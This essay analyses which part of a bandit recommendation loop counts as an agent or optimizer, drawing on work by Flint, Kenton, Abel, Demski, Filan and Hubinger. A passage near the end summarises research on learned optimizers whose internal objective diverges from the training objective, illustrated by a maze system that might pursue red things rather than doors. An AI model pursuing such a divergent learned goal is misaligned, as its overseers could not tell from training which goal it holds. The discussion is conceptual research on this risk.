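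The library's learner never receives the reward function, so a company can change the goal without retraining the learner. Suppose headline A has a click rate of 0.9 in world 1 and 0.1 in world 2, and headline B has the reverse. Starting from even odds, one click on A raises the probability of world 1 to 0.9. The predicted click rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B. If all clicks are worth the same, A has the higher expected value. If a click on A earns 10 cents and a click on B earns 50, A is worth 8.2 cents per showing and B is worth 9, so a rule that picks the highest expected value shows B. The posterior is the same in both cases, so it seems odd to say that it wants clicks, money or anything else.

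The causal test also implies that the posterior alone isn't an agent. If a coin flip determines the headlines, the predictions have no effect on anything, yet the posterior still moves towards world 1 as clicks on A come in. The small learner's choice, by contrast, stopped responding to click rates once the headline had no effect on clicks.

In other designs, a prediction component can have its own goal. Kenton and colleagues analyze an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates the reward from each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. They model the critic as minimizing the squared difference between its estimate and the actual reward. Their procedure then finds two agents, a critic that aims for accuracy and an actor that aims for a high estimate. They also accept a coarser description with a single agent that aims for reward. They warn against treating the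 critic as the only agent, since that would suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the reward, when it plainly is.

The coarser description is also the natural one for a Bayesian bandit. The whole learner includes the posterior, the scoring and the decision rule, which together respond to click rates in order to increase whatever the reward function measures. The objection succeeds against the claim that belief updating is the agent, but it is much weaker against the claim that the agent is the complete procedure.

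In a headline recommender whose frozen snapshot contains both the reward function and the decision rule, the goal is still in the fixed policy that chooses headlines, while the ability to adapt is in the part that updates the posterior. In MSN's system, by contrast, the deployed policy needs no separate statement of what counts as a good outcome, because the update rule has already used the logged rewards to select that policy.

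## The view that the whole loop is the optimizing system

On a third view, the learner, the visitors and the logging service together form the optimizing system, and it is a mistake to look for one component that optimizes. The learner can't find the better headline by itself. Clicks go up only if visitors respond to what it shows and the logging service records their responses.

### Flint's definition

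Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) makes the general case for looking at whole systems. Flint calls something an optimizing system if it tends to reach a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and still moves towards those targets after a disturbance along the way. He calls the range of starting points the basin of attraction.

One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, later steps correct it and the answer comes out the same. The same interference would make most programs crash or give a wrong answer. Billiard balls rolling on a table also come to rest, but moving one of them changes where they stop, so they aren't an optimizing system.

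The definition of an optimizing system covers everything involved, including whatever makes the changes. On a building site, the system includes both the builders and the materials. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back, and the finished house still matches the blueprint.

For a bandit loop, the target states could be those in which the server shows each visitor the headline they are most likely to click. The starting points are all the policies the server might hold, as long as visitors keep coming and the logging and updates work. On the site with ten cities and two headlines, only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to give each city a headline is best, so the target is small. With two headlines and no cities, the target is half of the possible snapshots, which is not small, but the example can still show how a loop recovers.

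A reviewer of Flint's essay thinks describing agents requires a continuous scale from worse to better states, rather than a set of target states. A scale also suits clicks better. The small learner never settles permanently on the better headline, so "recovery" has to mean a return to its usual click rate.

### Five disturbances

Suppose the small learner keeps following its repeat-or-switch rule for many visits in world 1. Whichever headline is on screen, A has a 90% chance of coming next, so the loop keeps averaging 0.82 clicks per visit, as it did on the second visit.

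The table gives the expected clicks if something goes wrong just before a visit, when the headline for that visit is already on the server.

| Disturbance | Clicks on that visit | Clicks per visit afterwards | What restores the clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone overwrites the snapshot with "show B" | 0.10 | 0.82 | The update rule, using the visitor's response |
| The click rates swap | 0.18 | 0.82 | The update rule, using the visitor's response |
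| The update job stops | 0.82 | 0.82, or 0.18 if the rates then swap | Nothing |
| Clicks get lost and every visit counts as "no click" | 0.82 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| The log reverses clicks and non-clicks | 0.82 | 0.18 | Nothing |

The first case is much like the square-root program. The corrupted snapshot wastes one visit by showing B, and the visitor's failure to click B usually brings A back. The loop recovers from a swap in the same way. The snapshot doesn't contribute to the recovery in either case, because it is what the update rule has to replace.

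When the update job stops, there is a 90% chance that the server holds "show A". In that case the site does better than before, with 0.9 clicks per visit, because the learner no longer abandons A after an unlucky visit. But the site can't recover from any later disturbance, so a good click rate is poor evidence that a loop is still an optimizing system.

The effect of losing the logs depends on how the software treats missing data. If it counts missing data as no click, the learner switches after every visit, and each headline gets half the visits in either world. If it skips visits without a record, the last snapshot stays in place, as if the update job had stopped. Losing only old records doesn't affect the small learner, which uses only the latest visit. Thompson sampling would have to start again from its prior, unless someone had saved its current estimates.

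### How the log sets the target

The reversed log is different because the loop keeps working. Visitors in world 1 still click A, but the learner receives each click as a failure, so it switches to B and shows it on 90% of visits from then on. If someone overwrites the snapshot with "show A", B has a 90% chance of being back one visit later. If the click rates swap, the chance of a click rises to 0.82 for one visit and then falls back to 0.18. The loop still recovers from the same disturbances, but it now returns to the headline that people click less often.

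Flint discusses a robot whose goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. Flipping the sign of a few computations in its code would make it take the ball to the highest point instead, and it would still overcome obstacles on the way. He calls this property "retargetability", and Kenton and colleagues call it "redirectability". A ball rolling downhill on its own doesn't have it, since no tiny change would send the ball somewhere else.

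The loop's target therefore depends on both what is logged as a reward and the update rule. The reversed learner, which switches after a click, has the same effect as a reversed log, and combining the two restores the high click rate. But companies often use a standard update rule that treats larger rewards as better, so in practice they set the target by choosing what to log.

*Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the retailer Target, where a bandit chooses and orders seven product-recommendation modules on the company's pages. The system logs a 1 if a shopper clicks a module and a 0 otherwise, and retrains daily on recent data. In an A/B test of almost two weeks, click-through on the website was 4.9% higher than with a fixed order. The developers plan to reward purchases and additions to the cart as well, which would give the loop a new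 objective even if they didn't change the algorithm.

The outcome a company cares about may come too late to train on. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) presents a version of Thompson sampling that learns from intermediate signals while the true reward is pending. In an A/B test on Spotify's podcast recommendations, it did better than methods that ignored those signals.

Rewarding a bandit for an early signal can also worsen the outcome the signal stands in for, even when no one has flipped a sign. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) studied push notifications at Thumbtack, an online marketplace. The company cared about conversions over 30 days but rewarded its bandit for a same-day signal. Users who gave the signal were more likely to convert, but across the five messages, the signal and conversions had a correlation of about −0.8, so the messages that did best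 on the signal tended to convert worst. Five messages are too few to establish this pattern, and Lee and colleagues call the case an anecdote. They also built a simulation with the same kind of misleading signal, in which they knew the right answer. There, a policy that maximized the signal chose the worst message and got 50% fewer conversions than random choice.

A loop whose reward leaves out conversions would keep correcting itself towards the wrong message, however many updates it made. People at Thumbtack found the problem by comparing the logged reward with an outcome that the bandit wasn't given.

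### Faults and recoveries in deployed systems

Real loops have had most of these problems. In older work on MSN, Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of data and tested it on the next two days without updating it. On day 2, its click rate was 73% of that of a policy trained on the same day's data, and on day 3 it was only 46%. When they instead replayed a full day to a learner that kept updating, it overtook the editors' ranking after about 65,000 interactions, which takes about a minute at 1,000 requests a second. By the end of the day, it was 42% ahead.

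Running the update job isn't always enough to keep a loop responsive, because most online learning algorithms gradually become less sensitive to new data. MSN's system reset its learning rate every day to keep up with the news. *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026) describes a fantasy-sports system that has served more than 6 million users, and its developers are still exploring ways to discount old data and detect changes. A loop that recovers well from a corrupted snapshot can therefore still adapt slowly when tastes change.

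The MSN design handled lost data fairly well. Message queues could replay up to seven days of data, so after a failure the learner loaded its last saved model and processed everything that had arrived since. Wrong data is harder to handle. Agarwal and colleagues added faults they had met in practice to correct MSN logs, then compared a policy's apparent performance on the faulty training data with its performance on later, correct data. Without faults, the two figures were within 5% of each other.

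One of these faults came from the editors, who sometimes locked a story in place. If the log records the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's choice, the correction for uneven showings is wrong. In simulations, overriding 10% of the choices in this way made the two performance figures differ by a factor of 3. The factor was 8.7 when the training data included a feature marking which story the system had chosen, because that feature isn't available when the system has to choose. These simulations show that a loop can go wrong without any warning from its own performance estimate, but not how often the faults occur.

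Engineers also had to repair faults that the loop could not. One MSN model performed badly because the team had initialized it from a model trained on too narrow a range of data. This triggered a bug that limited its predictions to a range incompatible with the actual rewards. More clicks would not have fixed the bug, and the team found the cause by reproducing the run offline.

People may also be needed to supply new options. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) describes a trial of a Thompson-sampling system that sent messages to inactive users of a delivery app. The trial had about 8.8 million users, a tenth of whom got the usual messages for comparison. Marketers added and refined content for the first four months, and then the system learned by itself from a fixed library for seven more. The increase in days on which users opened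 the app from a notification fell from 65% to 57%, and the increase in days with any engagement from 2.8% to 2.4%. The gains held steady for about four months after the marketers stopped, then began to decline.

The researchers work for the company that sells the system. The two phases also ran one after the other, so users may have grown used to the messages. But a learner that chooses among existing messages can't write a new one, so the marketers plausibly contributed to the results.

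The "users" in a loop can also be machines. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) describes a bandit that tunes communication between GPUs, the chips used for training AI models, with measured delay as its feedback. The bandit beat a method that tried the options once and then committed to one. It only matched carefully tuned selectors that had learned from existing data on average, since being able to recover helps little when conditions hardly change, but it had a small advantage in the slowest cases at larger scales.

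### When people do some of the learning

MSN's readers only respond to what the server shows them, but people on a review site choose for themselves, and their choices produce the data for everyone who comes later. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a bandit problem in which a different person makes each choice. Each person sees the earlier results and picks what looks best, without exploring for the benefit of others. The paper proves that such a group can fail to learn which option is best.

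Suppose restaurant A satisfies 60% of its customers, restaurant B satisfies 50%, and each has one review. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that A's review is bad and B's is good. In that case, A's average is zero and B's will always be higher, so nobody who goes by averages will try A again. The records are accurate and each person's choice is reasonable, but the group never corrects its preference for the worse restaurant.

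This suggests that feedback alone doesn't make a loop an optimizing system. Some part of the loop also has to try options that currently look worse. At MSN, the third of choices made at random did this, and a UCB bonus would do it by eventually sending someone back to restaurant A.

People and machines can also divide up the learning. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a person who doesn't yet know which options they like and learns this from the rewards. A machine decides which arm to pull, but it sees only which arm the person asks for, not the reward. The researchers found that the person who plays best alone isn't always the best partner for the machine, because the choices of someone who does worse alone may reveal more about the rewards.

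For example, someone who follows the repeat-or-switch rule reveals with every request how the last round went. Alone, they keep losing 0.08 clicks per round. The machine has the memory they lack but can't observe rewards. Together they have all the information that UCB needs, and their loss per round can shrink towards zero. It would be hard to say which of the two is doing the optimizing. Real people don't follow such a neat rule, and a machine that misinterpreted their choices could make things worse.

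### Whether the loop contains an agent

So far this supports calling the loop an optimizing system, which isn't the same as calling it an agent. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, take the further step. They argue that a system can have agency that emerges from the interaction of simpler parts. Their position paper is mainly about language models that use tools and work with each other and with people, but their definition is general. A system has "functional agency" if it can

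- generate actions towards an objective, using information from its environment,
- represent how actions relate to outcomes, and
- adapt when that relationship changes, so that its performance holds up or improves.

They base this on Kenton and colleagues' definition, and it likewise excludes the thermostat. Functional agency comes in degrees, depending on how sophisticated each of the three abilities is.

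At MSN, the abilities on this list are split across machines. The front-end server generates actions but doesn't adapt. The update rule estimates outcomes and adapts, but it doesn't show articles to users. Neither has functional agency alone, but the two have it together once the logging service connects them, so in this modest sense agency can arise from parts that lack it.

This argument doesn't make the readers part of the agent. In Miehling and colleagues' scheme, the people inside an agentic system set its task, clarify it and approve actions, and everyone else belongs to the environment. MSN's editors and engineers fit the first group better than a reader who clicks on a football story does.

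Kenton and colleagues call Flint's proposal insightful but object that it doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which part is its environment. They doubt that redirectability can settle this, because intervening almost anywhere in a system changes the outcome. The bandit loop supports their objection. Reversing the log redirects the loop in exactly the same way as reversing the update rule, so redirectability doesn't distinguish between them, even though a service that only records clicks is an unlikely agent.

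Flint would reply that an optimizing system need not contain an agent. A tree grows towards its full size and keeps growing if someone cuts off a branch, but no separate part of it optimizes the rest. He also points out that a person trying to make money needs a liver to do it, but he thinks it makes little sense to ask whether the liver does the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

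The reply is more convincing for trees than for bandits. Flint accepts that some systems divide into a part that acts and a part that the first acts on. These systems may cope well with changes to the second part and badly with changes to the first. A robot moving a vase can cope if someone shifts the vase, but small changes to the robot may disable it. The bandit loop divides in a similar way. It recovers when someone overwrites the snapshot or when tastes swap, but not when someone stops the update job or reverses the log.

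By this standard, the update rule and the logging belong to the part that acts, and the visitors to the part it acts on. The snapshot is harder to classify. The loop can repair it, which suggests that it is one of the things being optimized. But a robot might also recover if someone pushed its arm, and the arm is still part of the robot.

The reviewer of Flint's essay treats agency as optimization plus learning, so an agent must also succeed in worlds it doesn't know in advance. Trees don't obviously meet this condition. Without the learning condition, the reviewer argues, a theory meant to identify dangerous AI would also have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming. The bandit loop meets the condition in both headline worlds, but only because it contains a learner. Someone could therefore accept that the whole loop is the optimizing system and still say that the learner is the agent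 inside it.

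## The view that the answer depends on the boundary chosen

The same loop can be an optimizing system under one description and contain an agent under another. Perhaps neither description is the true one, and we must decide how to look at the loop before we can say which part is the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend this position for agency in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper with Abel as first author, listed the boundary between agent and environment among the field's open questions.

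### Four conditions and four choices

The argument starts from a definition of agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde developed for living things and robots in *Defining Agency* (2009). Abel and colleagues restate it as four conditions: an agent has a boundary separating it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal.

"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that an observer must make a choice before checking for any of the four properties of an agent. For the boundary, the paper uses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For the source of action, the observer chooses which causes to include in the model. Kenton and colleagues had already said that their test for agents depends on the choice of variables.

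An observer needs a principle for ruling out empty goals. Without one, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If every outcome is worth zero, any behavior is optimal, so behavior alone can't reveal a goal. The observer also has to decide which changes in behavior count as adaptation. A policy that shows different readers different articles responds to its input, but the policy itself is a fixed function.

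Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame. The table applies the conditions to the bandit loop.

| Condition | Fixed policy | Learner | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Around the snapshot on the server | Around the snapshots, the memory and the update rule | Around the learner, the log and the visitors |
| Source of action | Yes, if the model covers a single visit | Yes, if the model also covers how policies arise | Doubtful, since little remains outside for it to act on |
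| Goal | Clicks, if one policy serves many kinds of reader; none for "always A" | High logged reward | A return to its usual click rate |
| Adaptation | Only if different articles for different readers count | Yes, if a change of policy counts | Yes, but through the learner |

Two people could fill in the first two columns differently and still agree about everything that will happen on the site.

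### Moving the random numbers and the log

Smaller changes to the boundary also affect the answer. MSN's policy picked at random on a third of visits, so with ten candidates an article other than the favorite appeared about 30% of the time. If the random number generator is part of the policy, those choices come from the policy. If the generator is outside, the policy is a fixed rule that receives a random number along with the reader's details, and those choices originate outside it. The homepage looks the same either way. The boundary matters more for the small learner, because a coin flip decides its first headline. If the coin is outside the learner, the learner contributes only the decision to repeat or switch.

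The goal attributed to the agent depends on whether the boundary includes the log. When the log reverses clicks and non-clicks, the learner mostly shows the less popular headline. If the log is part of the agent, the agent now has a new goal of avoiding clicks. If the log is outside, only the agent's environment has changed, and the learner still has its old goal of a high recorded reward. It is doing as well as ever at that goal, since the log now records a success on 82% of visits.

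Even the visitors could be the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from past signals to the next action, and an environment as a function from past signals to the next observation. Swapping actions and observations turns an agent into an environment and vice versa. Visitors receive headlines and return clicks, so they fit this definition of an agent as well as the learner does. However, the definition doesn't include goals, so it leaves most of the question open.

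### What changes with the boundary and what doesn't

For the first condition, Abel and colleagues rely on Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). Jiang considers a program that shrinks a game's screen image before a neural network processes it. The shrinking step can count as part of the program or as part of the game. For many algorithms, this choice doesn't affect behavior, but it changes quantities that theorists use to describe them, including the optimal policy and the best achievable reward.

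The two-headline example shows how this can happen. Suppose 90% of visitors in world 1 would click only A and the other 10% only B, which gives the same click rates as before. If a visitor's type is hidden, the optimal policy is "always A", which gets 1.8 clicks over two visits. If the boundary is drawn to include the type in the context, the optimal policy shows each visitor the headline they would click and gets 2 clicks.

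The fixed rule and the small learner can't read the type, so they get the same clicks as before. But the fixed rule's regret rises from 0 to 0.2, and the small learner's from 0.48 to 0.68. Jiang discusses an extreme boundary of this kind, which puts the outcomes of all random events into the starting situation. An algorithm then has to compete with an agent that knows every outcome in advance.

A standard performance guarantee can also change with the boundary. Jiang's contextual bandit has only one option. It can be described as a set of contexts, half of which always give a reward of 1 and the rest always 0, or as a single context that gives a reward of 1 half the time. A learner that can't tell the contexts apart averages 0.5 either way. The guaranteed minimum average is 0.5 under the second description but −0.5 under the first, which is useless because the reward is never negative.

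This weakens one argument for the learner. UCB's regret per visit shrinks to zero only against a benchmark without access to the visitors' types. Against a benchmark with access to them, UCB would keep getting about 0.1 fewer clicks per visit. The comparison between the fixed rule and the small learner still holds, though, because the gap between them is the same under either boundary. As Jiang points out, a given policy's expected reward doesn't depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and adding up the rewards.

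Jiang's result is about the mathematics of reward, not agency, so it supports Abel and colleagues only when a judgment about agency relies on a quantity that changes with the boundary, such as regret. The swap test doesn't need an optimal policy, but it does depend on which variables are chosen.

### Whether "relative" means "arbitrary"

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, but this need not make one verdict as good as another. Speed also depends on the frame. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but each can be measured, and a simple rule converts one to the other.

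In the bandit loop too, if the frame is the learner and the variables include the click rates, the swap test gives the same result whoever runs it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the goal an observer attributes to a system, which might differ between observers, and the system's dynamics, which are physical and can be tested.

Abel and colleagues don't give a rule for converting between frames. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and don't define frames formally. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle, following Dennett.

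The paper's supporting claims are also more modest than its title. For example, it claims that plausible frames disagree about whether many systems adapt, which leaves room for systems on which nearly all frames agree. "Always A" counts as a click-seeker only in a very permissive frame, while the learner counts as one in several, so verdicts that depend on a frame are not all arbitrary.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply part of the missing rule with a test for when a coarse model with one agent faithfully summarizes a detailed model with several. They change something in the detailed model, translate the change into the coarse model, and check that both give the same probabilities for what follows. The actor-critic system passes, which justifies the single-agent description that Kenton and colleagues had accepted without showing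 why it was legitimate.

Data can also be evidence against a description. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, whose votes set pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new levels by treating each country as one agent. When the median vote decided, this method reduced the error by 88.6% compared with assuming that nothing had changed. When one random citizen decided, its predictions were 9.3% worse than that baseline. The model may have been hard to fit in the second case, and the simulation is only a proof of concept.

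The paper also proves a limit on redescription. If all the parts behind a coarse variable keep the same rule whatever the other mechanisms are, and the coarse description doesn't blur their inputs, then the coarse variable is at most an agent in the trivial sense that anything is optimal when all outcomes are worth the same. For example, if two sites both run "always A", calling them one company-wide policy doesn't produce a non-trivial agent. Someone who considers the fixed policy an agent could object that the proof assumes what is in dispute, since its definition requires a non-trivial agent's behavior to change when other mechanisms do.

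### Boundaries that don't come from an observer

Barandiaran and colleagues would reject how Abel and colleagues use their definition. Their first condition requires a system to define its own individuality, which is stricter than requiring it to have a boundary. A table, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. They argue that even a simple proto-cell, by contrast, distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and would need another observer, and so on forever.

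The regress is a serious problem for explaining how agents come to exist. It matters less to someone who only wants to measure a given system, just as a person can measure a train's speed without knowing how fast the Earth is moving.

The two sides reach similar conclusions about bandits. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the original conditions to language models such as ChatGPT and conclude, without mentioning any frame, that they are not autonomous agents. Such a model isn't produced or even directly affected by its own activity, and it doesn't generate its own goals. A bandit learner differs in one respect, because its choices determine the data that change it. But it doesn't build or maintain itself, and people choose its reward. By this standard, none of the software in the loop is an agent, and any boundary around part of it is drawn by people.

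A statistical test might supply the boundary instead. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) proposes that a pattern in space and time is an entity if every part of it makes the other parts more probable. With the small learner in world 1, the sequence "A appears, the visitor clicks, A appears again" has probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. For every way of dividing the sequence, the product of the parts' probabilities is at most 0.405, so the sequence counts as an entity. It includes the visitor's click, which favors a boundary wider than the software. But soap bubbles also count as entities, and the modeler still has to choose the variables. Biehl also leaves goal pursuit undefined, so the test can identify candidates for agency but can't be used to choose between them.

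### Three questions about a bandit

Two claims about where agency resides contradict each other only if they use the same frame. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a preprint with its own theory of agenthood, limits its comparisons to cases with the same choices about what to observe and for how long. If predictive power guides the choice of frame, that choice depends on what someone wants to know.

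A narrow frame suits an editor who wants to know what the site will show next. The boundary goes around the policy on the server, and the variables cover a single visit. The editor can ignore the update rule until the next policy goes live. It makes sense to put the random number generator inside the boundary, since the editor can't know its next number and can only forecast odds. Attributing a goal to the policy is worthwhile if it makes the forecast easier, as it may when the policy serves many kinds of reader.

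The question of how the site will respond if its users change is about the learner, so the boundary should go around the learner. The visitors are then outside the boundary, the click rates are among the variables, and a new policy counts as adaptation. The model also needs to include the log, because reversing the log reverses the response. This frame distinguishes the two sites that look identical after a click on A.

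This view becomes harder to use if the users are also learning. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) studies one decision-maker among others that learn. If the others keep their policies fixed during an episode, treating them as part of the environment changes neither the decision-maker's behavior nor its expected reward. They update between episodes, so its environment changes even though the rules of the whole game stay the same. For a bandit, this suggests that a short forecast can treat users as part of the environment, while a longer one needs a model of how they learn, which makes the whole loop the natural unit.

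The third question is who or what set the goal, and answering it requires a boundary that includes the people who decided what to log. One could test this by changing what the company wants and checking whether the logged reward changes too. At Thumbtack, people, not the bandit, chose the same-day signal. Extending the boundary to the visitors doesn't help, because they affect which message earns the reward but not what counts as a reward. If the whole loop consists only of the learner, the visitors, the logging and the update jobs, it also leaves out whoever set its goal.

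## Whether a bandit algorithm searches or steers

Two people can draw the boundary around the same learner and still disagree about whether it optimizes, because "optimize" can mean searching through many options for a good one or steering a course on which every step counts. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, separates these activities in *Selection vs Control* (2019), and the bandit problem is his main example of a case where the distinction is unclear.

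### Selection, control and the bandit

Demski calls searching "selection". His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate, such as a set of weights for a neural network, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries again. Trying thousands of poor candidates uses computing time but does no other harm, because only the final output matters. Trying one candidate doesn't make the others better or worse.

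He calls steering "control", and his standard example is a heat-seeking missile. The missile has sensors and can change course, but it makes only one flight, so it can't turn left, see the result and then go back to try turning right. Each turn also affects where it can go next.

Success is harder to measure for control than for search. An observer can compare the output of simulated annealing with a candidate picked at random. For the missile, the observer has to imagine flights that never happened and choose which to use for comparison, and regret is a comparison of this kind.

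A thermostat is also a controller, because it measures the temperature and corrects it without comparing alternatives. Demski ranks it above a bottle cap, which has no meaningful sensors or way to act, and below a chess program. The chess program is a controller because it has to play one game well, but it chooses each move by searching through many alternatives. Demski thinks things become "agent-like" somewhere below the chess program in this ranking.

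In a textbook bandit problem, the headlines a site has already shown don't change how likely visitors are to click a given headline. Options in selection behave the same way. Demski still calls the bandit a control problem, because every choice has consequences. When a visitor ignores a headline, the site learns something about it but also loses a click.

The algorithms from the running example fall at different points on his scale. "Always A" is close to the bottle cap, since it acts but senses nothing. The small learner is like a thermostat, because it detects a failure to click and corrects by switching headlines, without comparing the two. UCB is more like the chess program, because it scores every option before each choice and each choice has real consequences.

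### Four ways to draw the line

Demski has no formal definition of the distinction, but he considers several criteria and has doubts about all of them. The table shows how the criteria apply to the fixed policy, the learner, and an A/B test followed by a launch.

| Criterion | Fixed policy | Learner | A/B test, then launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the options | None | Noisy, for the option shown | Noisy, until the test ends |
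| Do choices change how good later options are? | No | No | No |
| Which results matter? | Every visit | Every visit | Mainly those after the launch |
| Does it compare options internally? | Only if it scores them | UCB does, the small learner doesn't | Yes, once |

The quality of feedback doesn't reliably separate selection from control, even though an ideal selection process can evaluate any option perfectly and a controller learns the full outcome only when it is too late to change it. Demski points out that stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, searches with imperfect feedback. A thermostat with perfect information would still be a controller. Feedback also doesn't separate the learner from the A/B test, since both rely on clicks from a limited number of visitors.

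Demski also observes that less control is needed as evaluation gets easier. MSN's update rule could use one log to estimate how well many different policies would have performed, so choosing a policy looks like selection. Choosing which articles to show still loses clicks, and it determines what goes into the log. This fits Demski's view that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it.

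In a textbook bandit, choices don't affect later options, whether the candidate agent is the policy, the learner or the whole system, so this criterion doesn't help locate agency. When a bandit picks headlines for real readers, they may get tired of one, which would make the problem more like control.

Demski thinks the best criterion is whether a process works offline, where only the end result matters, or online, where each result does. This criterion separates the A/B test from the learner, provided the company accepts losing clicks during the test in exchange for information. The test leaves behind a fixed policy, and every visit matters once that policy is launched. Demski still thinks something is missing, because natural selection is obviously selection but looks more like an online process.

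His last suggestion is that selection and control are two kinds of analysis. Selection describes what happens inside a process, such as which options it tries and how it evaluates them, whereas control describes from the outside how well the process performs. *Selection vs Control as distinguishing different types of “space of possibilities”* applies this to the missile. A guided missile is always a controller with respect to real flights, but if it searches an internal map for a route, it is performing selection on that map. UCB can likewise be analysed both as a search over scores and as a way of steering a site through its visits. With "always A", there is nothing for the internal analysis to describe.

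### The internal-search definition

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), whose definition of an optimizer covers only selection. The paper calls a system an optimizer if the system internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no search. Its designer did the searching, so the designer was the optimizer.

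Hubinger and colleagues ask when machine learning will produce a model that runs its own search, because such a model's objective might differ from the one used in training. They imagine a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors. In a bandit loop, the update rule corresponds to the training process and the snapshot to the model.

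"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, so MSN's update rule qualifies. UCB also fits the paper's wording, although its score includes the bonus for uncertainty. The small learner doesn't qualify, because it has no scores and never compares anything, yet it usually finds the better headline by the second visit and passes the swap test. Demski raises a similar objection with the example of plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated surroundings without any apparent search.

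Hubinger and colleagues partly anticipate this. They worry about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that search gives a system enough structure to have one. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

The case for looking inside a system comes largely from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he revisits his essay on bottle caps, which criticized a popular kind of definition, under which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is achieved more fully than it would be if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap passes this test. So does a person's liver with respect to their bank balance, since people without working livers don't earn much, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing the balance.

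"Always A" is another counterexample. In world 1 it gets more clicks than either random choice or the small learner. It would therefore be a better optimizer of clicks than the learner under a definition based only on outcomes, even though it would show A in any world.

Filan later found that such definitions can also miss real optimizers. He adapted Frankfurt cases, thought experiments from moral philosophy in which people are responsible for what they do even though they couldn't have done otherwise. For a similar case, suppose engineers at a headline site keep a spare copy of the learner that takes over at once if the main one stops or goes wrong. Removing the main learner would then make no difference to clicks, even though it was surely optimizing them while it ran.

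In the discussion of the bottle-cap essay, one participant argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize them. Bubbles in boiling water, for example, move about, grow and split, and can look almost alive to someone who doesn't know the physics. Another replied that even if they understood a system running UCB down to the physical level and could build one at will, it would still seem to them to be an optimization algorithm.

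That reply is an intuition, but I think UCB is a good example. Reading its code makes the optimizing easier to see, because the code explicitly compares scores. Reading the code of "always A" makes the optimizing harder to see.

### A scoring policy and a table that copies it

Frozen policies that behave identically are the hardest case for the internal-search definition. Suppose the site with ten cities can run its policy in two versions. One version stores a predicted click rate for each headline in each city, compares the two rates when a visitor arrives, and shows the headline with the higher one. The other is a ten-row lookup table that lists the headline to show in each city. Both versions show any given visitor the same headline.

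The scoring version meets the wording of the definition because it goes through the possible outputs and picks the highest-scoring one. The table doesn't, because it contains answers but no scores. Behavioral tests can't distinguish the two. Both count as probable agents in the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, and both fail the swap test.

Hubinger and colleagues might not accept the scoring version. They say that neural networks that classify images don't generally perform optimization. Yet such a network typically computes a score for every label, and the software reports the highest-scoring one. If that isn't a search, comparing two headlines may not be one either. But they do count a network as an optimizer if it predicts the outcomes of possible plans and looks for a good one, and the scoring policy does this with plans that are one step long.

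The difference between the versions matters more on a larger site. Suppose editors have 40 articles and offer the policy any ten of them at a time. The scoring version needs 40 predicted click rates for each city, while a table covering every set of ten would need about 848 million rows per city. If the scores depend on features such as topic, the scoring version can also score an article that nobody has offered before. The table has no row for that article, so the two versions are identical only on the inputs the table covers.

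An engineer can also redirect the scoring version more easily than the table. Changing "highest" to "lowest" in the scoring version makes it show every city the less popular headline. Getting the same result from the table means changing every row.

But some policies fall in between. A policy could store the 40 articles for each city in order of popularity and go down the list until it reaches one on offer. This is a kind of search, and the order represents what counts as better, but there is no explicit score. It is unclear whether this policy meets the definition, which suggests that internal search comes in degrees.

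The table's choices are good because whoever or whatever filled it in had already found out which headline does better in each city. The search took place earlier, as it did for the bottle cap. The predicted click rates in the scoring version also came from an earlier search. That version only makes the final comparison itself, which is a small part of the work.

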